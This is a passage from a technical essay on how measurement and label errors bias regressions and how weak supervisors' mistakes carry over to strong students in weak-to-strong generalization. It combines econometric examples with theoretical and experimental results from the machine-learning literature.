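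The correction for uniform rates made every coefficient in the table worse because it corrected for shrinkage that had mostly not occurred. The figures in the last column come from applying the correction to the published biases. Meyer and Mittag's own table has about 37 to 40 percent for one survey and 71 to 74 percent for the other, but those numbers match the size of the adjustment, not the remaining distance from the official records.

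The method that estimates the error rates from the labels alone did badly too. In the American Community Survey, it put the false-negative rate at 61 percent, compared with 26 percent in the records, and its probit coefficient on income was three times too large. In the Current Population Survey, it found almost no misreporting. It was unreliable even with the random flips, where its assumption of uniform error rates was true, and it improved greatly once Meyer and Mittag supplied the error rates from outside. They think it did badly mainly because it depends on the assumed form of the probit model. This is a reason to be cautious about the job-change estimates, which could not be checked against official records.

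Meyer and Mittag got much closer by using the linked records to predict each household's error rates from its characteristics. In the American Community Survey, this brought the probit coefficients on income and age to within 3 percent of those from the official records.

Meyer and Mittag expect few mistakes in the official records, apart from some wrong links between households and records.

### Ranking cases and using probabilities

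How much uniform shrinkage matters depends on what people do with the student's output. Suppose a team has time to inspect a hundred programs and wants those most likely to contain bugs. If a + b is below 1, the share of yes labels rises with the true probability, so a student that learns this share perfectly picks the same hundred programs as one trained on correct labels.

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result. Any cutoff on the correct ranking corresponds to some cutoff on the ranking learned from noisy labels. The student can therefore achieve the same combinations of false alarms and missed cases, though the best cutoff usually changes.

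Suppose a student outputs yes when its learned probability exceeds one half. Rearranging the formula shows that it outputs yes when the true probability exceeds (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b). This threshold is still one half if a and b are equal. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.4, the threshold is 0.82, and the student will output no in many cases where the true answer is probably yes.

The cutoff matters less when the inputs fully determine the true answer, so that every true probability is 0 or 1. The student then learns a probability of a for each true no and 1 − b for each true yes. If both error rates are below one half, all the student's yes-or-no answers are right. A supervisor that mislabels a random 10 percent of cases could therefore train a perfect student, with a PGR of 1. Blanchard and colleagues note that earlier theory had found training on the noisy labels is typically enough when the inputs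 determine the truth and a equals b, and that the noise only increases the number of examples needed.

The same student's probabilities would mislead anyone who took them literally. With a = b = 0.1, it never predicts less than a 10 percent chance of a bug, so a company that releases only programs with a predicted risk below 5 percent would release none. If 100 programs in 10,000 contain bugs, the student's predictions add up to 1,080 buggy programs. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct each prediction by subtracting a and dividing the result by 1 − a − b.

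Differential misclassification can also make the ranking wrong. With the error rates in the bottom row of the bug table, a student ranks long programs below short ones, although the long programs are twice as likely to contain a bug. Automated labelers can make such mistakes. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reports that a widely used classifier with 92 percent accuracy disproportionately mislabeled comments as toxic when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. A student trained on its labels could learn to rank those comments too high for toxicity.

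## What if the supervisor reports a best guess?

A supervisor who is unsure of the answer can shift the report toward more typical values. For example, someone who vaguely remembers earning an unusually large amount last year may report a little less, knowing that such years are rare. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, modeled such reports as optimal predictions. In the working-paper version, Hyslop and Imbens (2000) suggest that respondents who know they are unsure of a value may treat a question about it as a request for their best estimate.

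A supervisor's best guess is S = E[Y|Z], the average true outcome Y among all cases in which the supervisor sees the same cues Z. We call the difference between Y and S, written e, best-guess error.

This error is unrelated to the report. If reports of 3,000 euros were too high on average, the supervisor could do better by lowering them, so they would not be best guesses. The error must then be related to the truth. Since Y = S − e,

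Cov(e, Y) = Cov(e, S) − Var(e) = −Var(e),

which is negative unless the supervisor is always right. It also follows that Var(Y) = Var(S) + Var(e), so best guesses vary less than the truth, whereas reports with classical error vary more.

Berkson error is error that is unrelated to the reported value. *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (2013) cites Hyslop and Imbens's argument that people who report their food intake or exercise try to average over all the values they find plausible. According to *Berkson Error* (2026), predictions from a regression have this kind of error by construction.

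### Hedging in a regressor and in an outcome

In the earlier schooling example, true schooling had variance 3, the noise in the records had variance 1, and the estimated return was 0.75 times the true one. Suppose the clerk who compiled the records had hedged by moving each noisy figure a quarter of the way toward the average. The variance of recorded schooling would fall from 4 to 0.75² × 4 = 2.25, and its covariance with earnings would fall from 3β to 2.25β, where β is the true return. The slope would then be β, so the hedging would remove the attenuation.

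Suppose instead that schooling is correct and people hedge their pay reports in the same way. The noise in the reports averages out at each level of schooling, but the shrinkage does not, so the schooling coefficient falls by a quarter. Hyslop and Imbens state the same two results in their published abstract. Best-guess error causes no bias when it is in a regressor, but it biases the coefficient toward zero when it is in the outcome. They add that the direction and size of the bias depend on what the respondent knows, and they note in the working paper that coefficients can also be too large.

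### What the supervisor needs to know

A flexible student learns the average label at each value of its inputs. With best-guess labels, this is

E[S|X] = E[ E[Y|Z] | X ].

If the supervisor's evidence Z includes everything in the student's inputs X, the right side equals E[Y|X], and the student learns the best prediction it could make from X. The supervisor averages the truth within narrow groups of cases, and the student averages those averages within broader groups, which gives the same result as averaging the truth directly. The supervisor doesn't have to observe X, as long as knowing X would not change its guess.

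If instead X includes everything in Z and more, the student can compute the supervisor's guess, E[Y|Z], from its own inputs. It then learns that guess and ignores the rest of X.

In this example, Y = X + Z, where X and Z are independent and each has variance 1, so the true slope on X is 1. The table shows what a student whose only input is X learns from supervisors with different evidence. In some rows, the supervisor has a noisy reading, Y + v, of the true outcome Y, where v is unrelated noise with variance 1.

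| Supervisor's evidence | Label | Variance of label error | Slope on X | Variance of scatter around the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Z | X + Z | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X only | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z only | Z | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y + v | ⅔(Y + v) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Y + v, and X | X + ½(Z + v) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y + v, reported without hedging | Y + v | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A supervisor who knows only X and one who knows only Z are equally inaccurate, but the student learns the full effect of X from the first and none of it from the second.

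The factor of ⅔ is the reading's reliability, the ratio of the truth's variance (2) to the reading's variance (3). The best guess therefore keeps two thirds of each deviation from the average. Hedging makes the labels more accurate, lowering their error variance from 1 to 0.67, but it makes the student's slope worse. The raw reading doesn't have this problem because its error is classical and averages out. A supervisor who also knows X can hedge without making the slope worse, because it shrinks only its estimate of Z.

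Best-guess labels can also overstate the effect of an input that the supervisor lacked. Suppose that longer programs have more bugs and more comments, but that among programs of the same length, those with more comments have fewer bugs. Let the number of bugs be Y = L − 0.5C, where length L and comments C are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The two tendencies cancel, so the number of comments alone does not predict the number of bugs. A reviewer who knows only the length has a best guess of 0.75L. Programs with more comments tend to be longer and so get higher guesses, and a student that sees only the comments learns a slope of 0.375 when the true slope is 0.

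### Pay guessed from occupation

Economic historians often have to use best guesses as outcomes. The American census did not record individual wages before 1940, so many studies assign each person the median income of their occupation in 1950. *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Occupational Income Scores* (Saavedra and Twinam, 2017) tested this practice on the 1915 Iowa State Census, which did record earnings. Using the occupational medians understated the earnings gap between races by half and the gap between men and women by 95 percent.

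The scores assign the same pay to a man and a woman in the same occupation. They therefore capture differences in which occupations men and women enter but miss most of the pay gap within an occupation. Saavedra and Twinam show that the scores still capture some of that gap, because an occupation's average pay partly reflects who works in it.

They then built a new score that also used industry, race, sex, age and location, and the estimated gaps came very close to the true ones. The formula predicts this result when the guess takes account of the regressors. In their model, including a characteristic that is merely correlated with the regressor of interest also reduces the bias. Of 25 articles that Saavedra and Twinam found in leading journals, only four adjusted the scores for any demographic characteristic.

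### Economic growth and stock prices

*Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) applies the same idea to national statistics. A statistical agency estimates economic growth from incomplete data, and Nalewaik models its estimate as a best guess plus ordinary noise. He calls the part of true growth that the data do not capture "lack of signal error".

The agency revises its estimates as better data arrive. Between 1984 and 2004, the variance of quarterly growth in American gross domestic product (GDP) was 3.1 in the first estimates and 4.2 in the latest ones, so the first estimates were missing real variation. If they had contained mostly noise, the revised figures should have varied less.

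Stock prices may reflect information about the economy that the agency lacks, so the model predicts that the relation between growth and stock prices will look too weak. Nalewaik regressed three measures of growth on the same stock price changes from the current quarter and the previous six. The third measure was gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up incomes instead of spending and should equal GDP in theory.

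| Measure of growth | Sum of stock price coefficients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, first estimate | 0.149 | 0.055 |
| GDP, latest estimate | 0.221 | 0.060 |
| GDI, latest estimate | 0.337 | 0.069 |

Both increases are statistically significant. Corporate profits, which are part of GDI and affect stock prices directly, do not seem to explain its larger coefficient. When Nalewaik removed profits from GDI, the sum rose to 0.403. GDI may lack information too, in which case even its coefficient is too small. Nalewaik estimated that GDP captured at most 70 percent of the variance of true growth after 1984.

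The standard errors also rise as the data improve. Best-guess error removes variation from the outcome, so a regression on poor data can look more precise than one on the true outcome. In the earlier table, the reports from the supervisor who knows only X fall exactly on the line. Nalewaik warns that researchers can mistake this apparent precision for strong evidence about the true outcome.

Because the labels scatter less, a student needs fewer of them to learn the line. But anyone who tests the student against more labels from the same supervisor will overrate it. A student that predicts X matches the X-only supervisor's labels perfectly, while its errors relative to the truth have variance 1. Nalewaik makes the same point about economic forecasts checked against early GDP figures.

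### Calibrated labels from a weak model

A weak model can express its best guess on a yes-or-no question as a probability, called a soft label. Soft labels are calibrated if they match the true frequencies, so that 70 percent of the cases labeled 0.7 are true yeses. Calibration means that the error is unrelated to the label, as it is for any best guess, but it does not guarantee that the student will learn the right thing.

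Suppose again that 20 percent of short programs and 40 percent of long ones contain a bug, and that the two kinds are equally common. A weak model that labels every program 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, since 30 percent of all programs contain a bug. But a student trained on these labels learns that length makes no difference. For the student to learn the 20-point gap, the labels must be right on average within each group of cases that the student's inputs distinguish. A weak model that labels short programs 0.2 and long ones 0.4 meets this condition for a student that sees only length.

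Rounding these labels would undo the benefit. Both 0.2 and 0.4 round to "no", so the student would learn that no program has bugs. Drawing each label at random with the stated probability adds noise but leaves the averages correct.

In the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor and student read the same text, but the supervisor is a small model that can use only part of the information in it. Its evidence Z is effectively the features it can extract. Suppose it can judge a program's length but cannot recognize a memory error that nearly always causes a bug. It gives a short program with that error the same label, 0.2, as any other short program. A stronger student can recognize the error, but the labels for short programs do not depend on whether the error is present. A student that fits the labels perfectly will therefore copy the supervisor's guesses, and its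 PGR will be zero even though the labels are calibrated.

If a doctor has examined the patients and gives a best guess that takes full account of both the examination and the scan, a student trained on the scans alone learns the best prediction that the scans allow. But if the scans contain a pattern the doctor cannot see, the student will give it weight only to the extent that it correlates with something the doctor noticed.

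### Outcomes predicted from satellite images

Researchers who run experiments over large areas often cannot afford to visit every site. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) studies a common substitute. Researchers train a model to predict the outcome from satellite images, using places where they have data on both. They then apply the model to images of the experimental sites and compare its average predictions for treated and untreated sites. About half the papers with remotely sensed outcomes in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 used this method.

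The predictions are best guesses from the image, and the treatment is the regressor. Rambachan and colleagues assume that a given outcome produces the same distribution of images in both samples. When the training sample has no recorded variation in treatment, they also assume that the treatment changes the images only by changing the outcome. For instance, paying farmers not to burn their fields can affect a field's color only by changing whether it is burned.

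For a yes-or-no outcome with no other variables, the estimated effect then shrinks just as it does with uniform error rates. Let m₁ be the average prediction for burned fields and m₀ the average for unburned fields. By assumption, both are the same with and without the payment, so the difference in average predictions between treated and untreated fields is (m₁ − m₀) times the true difference in burning. If the predictions are yes or no, m₁ − m₀ equals 1 − a − b, the same factor as with uniform error rates.

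Suppose 40 percent of the fields in the training data burned, and that m₁ is 0.7 and m₀ is 0.2. The average prediction there is 0.4, which matches the true rate. In the experiment, the payment reduces burning from 60 to 40 percent, but the average prediction falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, so the estimated effect is half the true effect. When an image is ambiguous, the field is more likely to have burned if its owner received no payment, and the predictions do not account for this.

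Rambachan and colleagues prove that the estimated effect is always too close to zero under these assumptions, unless the images reveal the outcome perfectly. But the shrinkage can differ between groups, and the estimated average effect can then have the wrong sign. Suppose that a treatment raises the outcome by 20 points in half the sample, where m₁ − m₀ is 0.2, and lowers it by 10 points in the other half, where m₁ − m₀ is 0.8. The true average effect is +5 points, but the method gives (4 − 8)/2 = −2 points.

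The two-step method would be unbiased if the treatment and the sample gave researchers no information about the outcome beyond what the image already provides. That can be true of a measure through which the treatment works, such as a test score used to predict the later earnings of children in a school program. It is implausible for satellite images, because the outcome affects the image and not the other way around. Crossley, Levell and Poupakis (2022), in *Regression with an imputed dependent variable*, found a similar problem in survey research, where economists often use one survey to predict an outcome that is missing from another.

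Accurate predictions do not remove the bias. Rambachan and colleagues ran simulations based on forest cover in Uganda. Given one forested and one unforested area, the model they used scored the forested one higher about 97 percent of the time. The two-step method's 95 percent confidence intervals still contained the true effect as rarely as 25 percent of the time.

They also reanalyzed an experiment in Punjab, India, that paid farmers not to burn crop residue. They estimated that the offer reduced burning by 7.5 percentage points using the two-step method and by 14.1 points using their own. The second estimate has a standard error of 7.8 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 30 and includes the first. No one measured burning reliably across the experiment, so the true effect is unknown. This example is therefore weaker evidence of the bias than the mathematical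 argument.

### Supervisors that guess badly

Real supervisors may be neither calibrated nor purely noisy. In the earlier example, a supervisor with the reading Y + v might report k(Y + v), and the student's slope would then be k. If the supervisor reports the raw reading, k = 1, and if it reports its best guess, k = ⅔. Hedging too little puts k between ⅔ and 1, and hedging too much puts it below ⅔.

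A supervisor can also have the right evidence and misuse it. If it sees X and Z but overrates X and reports 1.3X + Z, the student learns a slope of 1.3. Nalewaik notes that such errors generally bias a regression, and we can't tell in which direction without knowing how the supervisor misuses its information.

A label can also resemble a best guess overall but not with respect to one input. In the German pay reports that Thurow studied, that input is nationality. Respondents presumably know their own nationality, so best guesses would have preserved the pay gap between nationalities, but the gap nearly disappeared in the reports. Someone who half remembers their pay probably doesn't adjust the figure for what other people of their nationality earn.

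## Does the result carry over from a regression to a strong neural network?

So far we have assumed that a flexible student with enough data learns E[S|X], the average weak label at each value of its inputs. This follows from the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to minimize.

### What training rewards

Take all the training cases with the same inputs, and suppose the student predicts p for each of them. With squared error, the average loss on these cases is

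E[(S − p)² | X] = Var(S|X) + (E[S|X] − p)².

The prediction does not affect the first term, and the second is zero when p = E[S|X].

Networks that answer yes-or-no questions usually train on cross-entropy. If the network gives yes a probability p, the loss is −log p for a yes label and −log(1 − p) for a no label. If a share s of the labels at a given X are yes, the average loss is −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p), which is lowest where s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p), so p = s. For labels of 0 or 1, this share is again E[S|X]. With soft labels, s is their average, and with more than two possible answers, the student learns the share of each.

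The student therefore reproduces exactly E[e|X], the part of the label error that its inputs can predict. The argument doesn't assume a linear model, so the result applies to any network flexible enough to match E[S|X] everywhere.

If a program samples its answers from the student's learned probabilities, it will repeat the supervisor's random mistakes. Always choosing the most likely answer avoids them, as long as the mistakes are in the minority.

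### A weak model repeats its mistakes

When the supervisor is a trained model with the same input text as the student, it gives each text the same score every time. Its label S is therefore a fixed function of the student's inputs X, with no random variation to average out. So E[S|X] = S, and the student learns all of the supervisor's error.

The weak model repeats even mistakes that arose by accident. If a few odd training examples led it to overrate a certain program, it will overrate that program every time. Drawing labels at random from its probabilities does not help, because the labels still average to the same probabilities.

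A supervisor with cues that the student lacks can avoid this problem, as a later section discusses. When both see the same text, unlimited weak labels lead an unrestricted student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, which is the outcome Burns and colleagues feared. Real students usually do better, so something must prevent perfect imitation. The student may be unable to fit some functions, its pretraining may make some functions much easier to learn than others, or its training may end before it has learned to reproduce all the supervisor's errors.

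All of these can make a student treat different texts alike. Suppose a supervisor overrates the bugs in programs indented with tabs and underrates them by the same amount in programs indented with spaces. A student that judges programs only by their length treats the two kinds alike. If they are equally common at every length, the errors cancel, even though each error is a fixed function of the program's text. A student that also detects the indentation can learn to reproduce the errors.

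### Errors outside the student's reach

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume that training selects, from the functions the student can represent, the one closest to the weak labels in mean squared error. The misfit is the mean squared error that remains between the student and those labels. If the truth is among the functions the student can represent, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. For example, if the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 2. If the student can fit the labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the student's error equals the supervisor's.

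The theorem also requires the set of functions to be convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when fine-tuning changes only a network's last linear layer. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost equaled the misfit.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, allow for a truth that the student cannot fully represent. Their result needs some notation:

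- f is E[Y|X], the best prediction of the truth from the inputs.
- e is the supervisor's label minus f. Because they compare the label with f and not with Y itself, this corresponds to E[e|X] in our notation.
- P turns any function into the closest one that the student can represent, and Q is what remains, so e = Pe + Qe.
- ‖ ‖² is the mean square of a function over the distribution of inputs.
- A = ‖Qf‖² is the student's error after training on correct labels.

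The supervisor's label is f + e, so the student learns Pf + Pe. Subtracting f leaves an error of Pe − Qf. These two parts are uncorrelated in the sense that the average of their product is zero, so their mean squares add:

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖².

The supervisor's error is ‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². The student therefore has a smaller error than its supervisor when ‖Qe‖², the part of the error it filters out, is larger than A.

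Pe is the fitted value from a regression of the supervisor's error on the student's features, the same regression that gave the bias in the schooling coefficient. For this kind of student, the error is harmless if it is uncorrelated with every feature the student can use. This condition is weaker than requiring the error to be classical relative to the inputs.

Suppose A is 1 and the supervisor's mean squared error is 5. If the student cannot reproduce 4 of the 5, its error is 1 + 1 = 2. If it cannot reproduce only 1 of the 5, its error is 1 + 4 = 5, no better than the supervisor's. So an accurate supervisor can be a worse teacher than an inaccurate one. In an artificial set of supervisors with structured errors, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. They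 leave open how often real supervisors behave this way.

A "strong" model can mean one whose features suit the task or one that can fit anything, and the formula also separates these two meanings. Suitable features make A small, which helps the student. If the student can fit anything, there is no Q part, so it copies every error.

When A is above zero, the misfit no longer reliably shows whether the student improves on the supervisor. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that are consistent with the same supervisor, student and unlabeled data, so collecting more unlabeled data can't distinguish them. The misfit is 1 in both cases. Under one truth, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training on the weak labels does harm. Under the other, the student lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25.

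These results are exact, but they assume squared error, unlimited weak labels and a student that is linear in a fixed set of features, such as a new last layer on a frozen network. The simple formula fails even for ridge regression, which shrinks a student's coefficients to prevent overfitting. If ridge shrinks a coefficient by 20 percent and the supervisor overstates it by 25 percent, the student's coefficient is exactly right, whereas correct labels would leave it 20 percent too small. Li and Cai add a term for this interaction and warn that omitting it can reverse the predicted sign of the gain. Their experiments all use synthetic data.

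Whether fine-tuning a whole network resembles this linear case is an empirical question. Several of these theories rely on earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning changes a pretrained model so little that a linear approximation describes it well. If so, prior knowledge matters because pretraining fixes the features, which determine P. Pretraining could also do harm if it included many outputs of the weak model, because the student might then have features that make the weak model easy to imitate.

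### Noise from the supervisor's own training

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines where the filtered error might come from. The supervisor learns from n labels that are right on average but have noise variance σ². This noise causes small mistakes in the supervisor's coefficients. The mistakes no longer change after training, but they lie along the supervisor's features, which may be largely unrelated to the student's.

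They illustrate this with a task in which models identify a car's brand from a photograph. A supervisor might rely on body shape and a student on the logo. The supervisor's mistakes then depend on body shape. If shape is nearly unrelated to the features the student uses, these mistakes act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many photographs.

Let d_w be the number of dimensions in the supervisor's features, d_s the number in the student's, and d_o their overlap. (The overlap can be fractional because the features may be partly aligned.) If the features follow a normal distribution and the student trains on N weak labels, the variance of its predictions is

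σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × [d_o + (d_s / N)(d_w − d_o)].

The supervisor's variance is σ²d_w / (n − d_w − 1). The student copies all of this variance in the dimensions it shares with the supervisor and shrinks the rest to d_s/N of its size.

Suppose d_w = 100, d_s = 50, the overlap is 20, n = 1,000 and N = 10,000. In the 80 dimensions that the student does not share, only 0.5 percent (50/10,000) of the supervisor's noise remains. The table compares the student with its supervisor and with copies of the student trained on the original kind of label.

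| Model | Training labels | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1,000 noisy labels | 0.111 |
| Student | 10,000 weak labels | 0.023 |
| Student | The supervisor's 1,000 noisy labels | 0.053 |
| Student | 11,000 noisy labels | 0.005 |

If both models' features can represent the task almost perfectly, the student closes about 83 percent of the gap in squared error between the supervisor and the student in the last row. It also does better than it would have by training directly on the supervisor's 1,000 labels. More weak labels would hardly help, because the 20 shared dimensions keep the variance at 0.022 or above.

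This calculation concerns sampling noise, the mistakes that would have been different if the supervisor had trained on another 1,000 examples. It gives no reason to expect the student to remove a systematic bias. If the people who wrote the labels consistently underrated long programs, every supervisor trained on them would tend to do the same. Dong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that labels are right on average. They allow the supervisor's features to miss part of the truth, but for that error they prove only an upper bound and assume that it is small compared with σ².

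In the simulations, the student's advantage over its supervisor depended on the size of σ² relative to the error from missing features. With σ² at 0.01, far above that error, and little overlap, the student clearly beat its supervisor once it had enough weak labels. With σ² at 0.0004, about the same size as that error, the student sometimes did worse than its supervisor. When models estimated people's ages from real photographs, PGR was again closely related to the overlap and to the dimensions of the two models' features.

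### What the supervisor could not learn

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) studies the error that remains when a supervisor lacks useful features. It compares the student with a ceiling, which is a copy of the student trained on correct labels. The gap depends on the part of the truth that the student can express through its main features but the supervisor cannot. The memory errors in the earlier example of calibrated labels belong to this part.

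Their simplest example ties this to best-guess labels. The truth Y has variance 1, and the supervisor has one useful feature, a noisy signal of Y with a reliability of 0.6. After training on correct labels, it reports

S = 0.6Y + 0.49ζ,

where ζ is unrelated noise with variance 1. Its error is −0.4Y + 0.49ζ, which has a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has a feature that equals Y exactly. It learns to predict 0.6Y, so the noise disappears and the shrinkage stays, for an error of 0.16. The supervisor has hedged, and the student copies the hedging.

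The student in this example also has a huge number of irrelevant features, which it uses to memorize the training labels almost perfectly, including the noise. The memorized noise barely affects its predictions for new cases, so a close fit to the training labels does not prove that a student will repeat its supervisor's errors on them. On new cases, the student's mean squared disagreement with the supervisor is 0.24, which equals its gain in accuracy, as the misfit theorem predicts.

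Xue and colleagues then tested whether the models' internal features predict which supervisors train a student well. They used 150 small transformers as supervisors for predicting properties of molecules, and 50 language models for language tasks. Their measure of what the supervisor misses but the student can represent correlated strongly with the student's error, even when they fine-tuned a whole 7-billion-parameter language model. This is some of the best evidence that the linear theory applies to real networks, though the measure ranks supervisors and does not trace individual mistakes.

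The measure needs no correct labels, which seems to conflict with Li and Cai's two truths that cannot be told apart. It can work because every supervisor in these tests was trained on correct labels, so the supervisor's mistakes came largely from the limits of its features. Human supervisors may have other sources of bias, which this measure would not detect.

### When more labels make the student worse

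In a regression on survey data, more answers bring the estimate closer to its limit, which is the true coefficient if the error in the outcome is uncorrelated with the regressors. With more labels, a strong neural network may instead get closer to reproducing its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so the extra labels can make it less accurate.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can outperform its supervisor even when both use the same linear features and training rule. The student trains until it fits its labels exactly. When there are fewer labels than features, many sets of coefficients fit, and the training rule selects the smallest, so the student cannot reproduce its supervisor completely. It does worse than the supervisor with too few labels because it misses too much of the truth, and it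 can lose its advantage with too many because it picks up the supervisor's noise. The range in between where it can do better depends on the noise and on how quickly the variance of the features falls off.

This seems to contradict the formula of Dong and colleagues, in which more weak labels always reduce the variance as long as N is above d_s, but the two results differ in what limits the student. In Dong and colleagues' model, the student's features already keep out most of the noise, so extra labels only make its estimates more precise. When the student and supervisor share all their features, only the shortage of labels keeps the noise out. Zeinalpour and Najafi find both patterns in a second model, where the student has more features than its supervisor, and conclude that the scarcer resource filters out the noise. They also cite a language model study by Busbridge and colleagues in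 which the student's advantage eventually vanished as the number of weak labels grew.

The training method can also filter noise. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes linear students trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, using one example or batch at a time. These students quickly learn the directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and barely learn the others before training ends. They therefore avoid much of the supervisor's noise in those other directions.

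### A different mix of cases

A restricted student averages errors over its training cases, so errors that cancel in one collection of cases may not cancel in another. Suppose a supervisor counts one bug too many in every script and one too few in every library. It looks unbiased when checked on equal numbers of each. But if the training set is 90 percent libraries and 10 percent scripts, the average label error is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and a student that cannot distinguish the two kinds learns to undercount.

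Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a subtler version, in which the supervisor has only sampling noise. Cases belong to a majority or a minority group, and the minority's share can differ between the supervisor's training data and the student's. The student outperforms its supervisor given enough weak labels if the shares match, but if they differ, the student can do worse even with unlimited weak labels.

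The reason is the same as in regression, where predictions are most precise near the average of the data. If the student shares none of the features the supervisor uses to tell the groups apart, it learns the supervisor's average prediction over the student's own mix of cases. When that mix is far from the mix the supervisor trained on, the average contains a large accidental mistake, and additional labels only repeat it.

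In one case covered by the formulas, the minority makes up 40 percent of the supervisor's data and 50 percent of the test cases, and the groups are far apart. The supervisor's error is 2.2 times a common noise factor. The student's error is 1.0 times that factor if the minority also makes up 40 percent of the student's data, but 2.8 times if the minority makes up only 10 percent.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with image models on four benchmarks, including one in which water birds usually appear in front of water. When the supervisor had trained on data with few unusual pairings, the student's average advantage was largest when its own data had equally few. Balancing the student's data reduced the advantage.

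The remedy retrains the student on the cases where it is most confident, using a loss whose target is no longer E[S|X]. With one setting of this loss, a student that sees 70 percent yes labels learns to give yes a probability of 84 percent. The retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

### Choosing the highest score

A student's scores can be right on average even though its highest scores tend to be too high. Suppose a team has the student score 100 answers and keeps the one with the top score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error that averages zero. The error in the top score is positive on average, because a positive error makes an answer more likely to be kept. Economists call this the winner's curse.

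If quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score is on average about 3.5 points above the mean. Half of that is error, so the score overstates quality by about 1.8 points. The overestimate is 1.1 points when the team chooses among 10 answers and 2.7 when it chooses among 10,000.

The curse comes from error that is unrelated to the truth, such as label noise that a finite training set did not average out. If the score were exactly E[Y|X], the curse would not arise, because the remaining error would be best-guess error, which is unrelated to the score. The team can correct the estimate by moving every score halfway toward the mean, which leaves the choice of answer unchanged. Hedging the student's final scores in this way removes the overestimate, although hedging in the supervisor's labels can bias the student.

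The right amount of hedging depends on where the answers come from. If a second model was trained to produce answers that the student scores highly, it may have found kinds of answers the student overrates. The amount of hedging estimated on ordinary answers will then be too small, even if the student's errors average zero over its training cases.

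## What happens when the same number of label errors is arranged differently?

If a student keeps only the errors it can reproduce, two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their 2023 paper by holding the number of wrong labels fixed and changing which labels were wrong.

### Errors the student can and cannot reproduce

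The first experiment used SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions. Burns and colleagues ran each question through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its features, the numbers that represent the text inside the model. The supervisors and the student were linear classifiers that used these features to answer yes or no. Each supervisor received only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features. The student received all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the features that supervisor didn't receive.

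The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct labels and then labeled another 13,000 for the student. Their accuracy ranged from 57.6 to 84.5 percent. For comparison, the experimenters randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on the supervisors' own labels did little better than the supervisors, while those trained on the randomly flipped labels became much more accurate than the labels they learned from.

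Agreement, the share of new questions on which the student and supervisor give the same answer, helps to explain the difference. On yes-or-no questions,

agreement = supervisor accuracy + share both get wrong − share only the student gets wrong.

A perfect student agrees with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. When the supervisor's errors are random flips, an imperfect student agrees less often than that. If the labels are 70 percent accurate and the student is right 90 percent of the time, they agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent of questions. With the limited-feature supervisors, agreement was well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the student was repeating the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement fell short of 100 percent, probably because the data were finite and the training rule lightly penalized large coefficients.

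For a third set of labels, the experimenters combined both kinds of error by adding random noise to the answers of the 300-feature supervisor, which was about 80 percent accurate. The student trained on these labels was roughly as accurate as the supervisor was without the noise. If the largest amount of noise, 0.1, means that one label in ten was flipped, the student learned from labels that were 74 percent accurate and reached about 80 percent. The random errors averaged out, but the student kept the errors it could compute from its features. Comparing the student with the noisy labels would therefore show an improvement, even though the student had only recovered the supervisor's original accuracy.

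### Six ways to place the errors

For some of the language tasks in the main study, Burns and colleagues compared a weak model's own labels with five artificial sets that had the same error rate. They made each artificial set by reversing some of the correct labels. Two of the sets depended on the ceiling model's confidence.

The table shows how each pattern would change the share of yes labels, E[S|X], if 30 percent of all labels were wrong. The percentages are hypothetical.

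| Labels reversed | Example | True chance of yes | Share of yes labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | Any clear case | 99% | 70% |
| Those with the longest prompts | A clear case with a long prompt | 99% | 1% |
| Those with the shortest prompts | A clear case with a short prompt | 99% | 1% |
| Those where the ceiling model is least confident | A borderline case | 55% | 45% |
| Those where the ceiling model is most confidently correct | A very clear case | 99% | About 0% |
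| The weak model's own errors | A case the weak model misreads | Varies | Varies |

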